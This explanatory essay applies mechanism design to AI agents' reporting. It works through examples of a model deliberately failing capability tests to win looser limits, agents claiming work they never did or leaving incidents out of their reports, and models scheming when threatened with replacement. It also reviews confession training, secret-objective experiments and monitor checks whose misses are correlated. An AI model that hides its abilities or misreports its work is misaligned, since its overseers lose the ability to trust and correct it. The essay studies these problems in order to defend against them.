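This example simplifies the paper's main one and uses invented figures. A customer's AI agent places orders, and the amount needed is equally likely to be anything up to \$100,000. The customer's loss is the square of the gap between the order and the need. The agent prefers to exceed the need by a fixed amount. If the customer knew that amount, the best spending limit would be \$100,000 minus that amount.

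Now suppose the AI agent could be either of two models. The weaker one can handle orders of up to \$60,000 and the stronger one orders of any size, and the customer sets the limit after a test of ability. If the weaker model over-orders by \$30,000 and the stronger by \$10,000, the customer would like a limit of \$60,000 for the weaker model and \$90,000 for the stronger. The stronger model gains nothing by failing the test, so the customer does as well as if it knew which model it had.

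If the weaker model over-orders by \$10,000 and the stronger by \$50,000, the customer would like a limit of \$60,000 for the weaker model and \$50,000 for the stronger. The stronger model can now get the higher limit by failing the test. If the customer is equally likely to have either model, the best policy is a limit of \$60,000 for both, so the test is useless.

A test can reveal a model's ability if passing gives the model more freedom, but not if passing gives it less. Many safety policies tighten restrictions on models that show dangerous abilities. This is sensible, but it gives models a reason to hide those abilities. A model can hide them without understanding the policy. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove only the models they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour they don't catch will survive.

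The one-sided rule doesn't apply to summaries of past work. An AI agent can't fake a skill in a test that requires it, but it can easily claim to have read a file it never opened. To check such claims, the operator needs records that the agent can't alter.

### How today's report affects tomorrow's permissions

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this approach to relationships that last many periods. An AI agent's report in one period can change what the operator lets it do later, so future permissions can reward or penalize honesty.

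The condition from the section on penalties, $r \le ps$, then applies to lost access instead of fines. For example, an AI agent might lose access to outside websites for one month if it admits an error, and for ten months if the operator discovers an error it hid. The agent then keeps more access on average by admitting the error if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

Tian also shows that sharing all information with everyone is not always best. In his example, a task is equally likely to be good or bad, and the principal's monitoring reveals which before the AI agent decides whether to carry on. The AI agent gains half a point from carrying on with a good task and loses one point from carrying on with a bad one, while the principal gains a point either way. If the principal shares everything it knows, the AI agent carries on half the time. Suppose the principal instead recommends carrying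 on with every good task and half of the bad ones. Two-thirds of the recommended tasks are good, so the AI agent breaks even on average by following the recommendation and carries on 75% of the time.

This result doesn't support withholding information from regulators, because the principal in the example knows everything and only the AI agent lacks some information. The result also depends on the principal gaining from bad tasks. Tian also proves that better monitoring never hurts a principal that can commit to its rules in advance and freely ignore information. An operator could therefore collect every monitoring result without letting each one change the AI agent's permissions.

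Several AI agents can also report on one another. Bergemann and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions about what each agent believes about the others, scoring these reports for accuracy can make honest reporting each agent's best strategy. Rewards in training cost the developer nothing and have no upper limit, unlike a fine on a small firm. But Tian finds a weakness when reports can vary continuously. If an agent gains 10 points for each percentage point by which it distorts a probability, and loses the square of the distortion, a distortion of five percentage points gains it 50 points and loses it only 25.

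### AI agents that supervise AI agents

In many systems, a supervising AI agent splits a task among subagents and combines their results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the supervisor faces hidden information and hidden action, much like the shipowner in the opening section. Each subagent has seen material that the supervisor hasn't, because models can hold only a limited amount of text at once. The supervisor also can't work out a subagent's behaviour from the subagent's internal numbers, and may not see its reasoning.

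Rauba and colleagues argue that reading everything would take the supervisor a lot of resources, which is why it delegated the work. They make a weaker case for their other condition, that the subagents' goals conflict with the supervisor's. They cite experiments in which models schemed when researchers threatened to replace them, but ordinary subagents may just make mistakes. Shared records may fix those mistakes, but better incentives don't. Subagents also earn no wage, so any incentive has to work through their training or permissions.

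Each extra layer can lose information even if nobody has a conflicting goal. If a subagent's report, the supervisor's summary and the operator's notice each leave out 20% of the incidents that reach them, only 51% of incidents reach the regulator. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, they found that AI agents required to delegate covered more of the files, but a large majority of the still incomplete reviews were misleading.

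### Training models to confess

Developers have tried to train models to disclose their own misbehaviour. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how the main answer scored.

Separating the confession from the answer matters because a model can otherwise lose points for honesty. Suppose a model skips a test, and its answer earns one point if it leaves this out and 0.6 if it admits it. Training then favours leaving it out. With a separate confession, the answer keeps its point and the model can earn more by admitting what it skipped. Charging operators less for incidents they report themselves follows the same principle.

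According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI's confession method missed few cases of misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but researchers can count a missed confession only if they find out about the misbehaviour another way. The method also needs a grader that can tell an honest confession from one that is only convincing. If the operator later uses confessions to retrain the model or cut its permissions, admitting misbehaviour again leads to a penalty.

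*Split Personality Training* proposes putting the honest "persona" in a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the persona can't change how the model does that work. OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both the main work and honest reporting, so it could in theory make the model worse at its tasks.

The most detailed results come from Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them it gave a wrong answer and admitted this when asked, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it. They then gave it long tasks with a secret instruction, such as to book flights only on one expensive airline, and told it to keep this secret. Before the training, it denied having a secret objective every time. Afterwards, its answers to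 a direct question separated runs with a secret objective from runs without one almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is one.)

The model was less reliable on the details, revealing between 28% and 100% of them depending on the task. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than starting with an open one, and questions about harm worked worst. The training also didn't stop the model from carrying out its secret instructions, or make it easier for a monitor to catch.

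Li and colleagues tested whether a model would reveal an instruction in its context, but not whether it could recognise its own mistakes or would admit to an aim it had learned in training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) comes closer to testing the last of these. It trained a model to switch to French whenever a trigger appeared, and tracked how often the model's self-report revealed this. The rate stayed near zero until the model had learned the behaviour, then rose above 50%, which suggests that the report reflected what the model had learned, not just the data it had seen.

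Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted quirk gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession. In Li and colleagues' experiment, up to 1% of the runs without a secret objective produced a false admission. If real secret objectives are rare, that rate is enough to make most confessions false, as with the online shop's AI agent in the section on several informants. When an agent confesses, the operator should therefore read the records before treating the confession as a finding.

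Asking an agent to be honest takes far fewer resources than training, but it is less effective. In Rocchia's experiment, adding "Be honest in your response." to the prompt cut the number of answers that didn't mention the missing data from 73 to 9 out of 100. But 83 answers still used the old data and only added a caveat.

### When two sources miss the same incidents

An operator could combine the AI agent's account with a separate check. Suppose the account misses 5% of incidents and the check misses 50%. If the misses are independent, both miss only 2.5% of incidents, so even a poor check halves the number that go undetected.

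That calculation fails if the incidents that are hard for one source are also hard for the other. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two miss rates and $\rho$ the correlation between the misses. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Out of 1,000 incidents, the account misses 50. Here is how many of those the check finds:

| Correlation between misses | Found by the check | Missed by both |
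|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 47 |
| 0.23 | 0 | 50 |

The highest possible correlation at these miss rates is only 0.23, and at that level the check would find nothing that the account missed. It would still find half of all incidents, so an operator that looked only at the check's overall record wouldn't notice the problem.

Rocchia's main experiment shows how this can happen. He asked the model to add a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In the second round of tests, 70 of 100 answers didn't mention the missing data, and neither did their records. The other 30 answers and their records all mentioned it. If the records had been independent of the answers, about 21 of the 70 records would have mentioned the missing data. Most of the records stated that nothing was unresolved. The comparison was exploratory and covered a single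 model, and another model judged both the answers and the records. But the result is a good reason not to count a second statement from the same AI agent as an independent source.

A check on an agent's account should use evidence other than the account itself. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares the claims in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. But like any verification, it has to start from a claim, so it can miss a break-in that the report leaves out. To find omissions, a check has to start from the record.

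Even then, both sources can miss an incident that the record doesn't contain, or one that looks harmless to the model that wrote the report and to a similar model that checks it. The operator can test for this by planting harmless incidents in practice runs. If the account misses 5% of incidents, it should miss about ten of 200 planted ones. An independent check that finds half of all incidents would have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding none of those ten, so finding none would be strong evidence that the check tends to miss the same incidents as the account. Finding five would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a check that finds only 30% of what the account misses would find at least five of the ten about 15% of the time.
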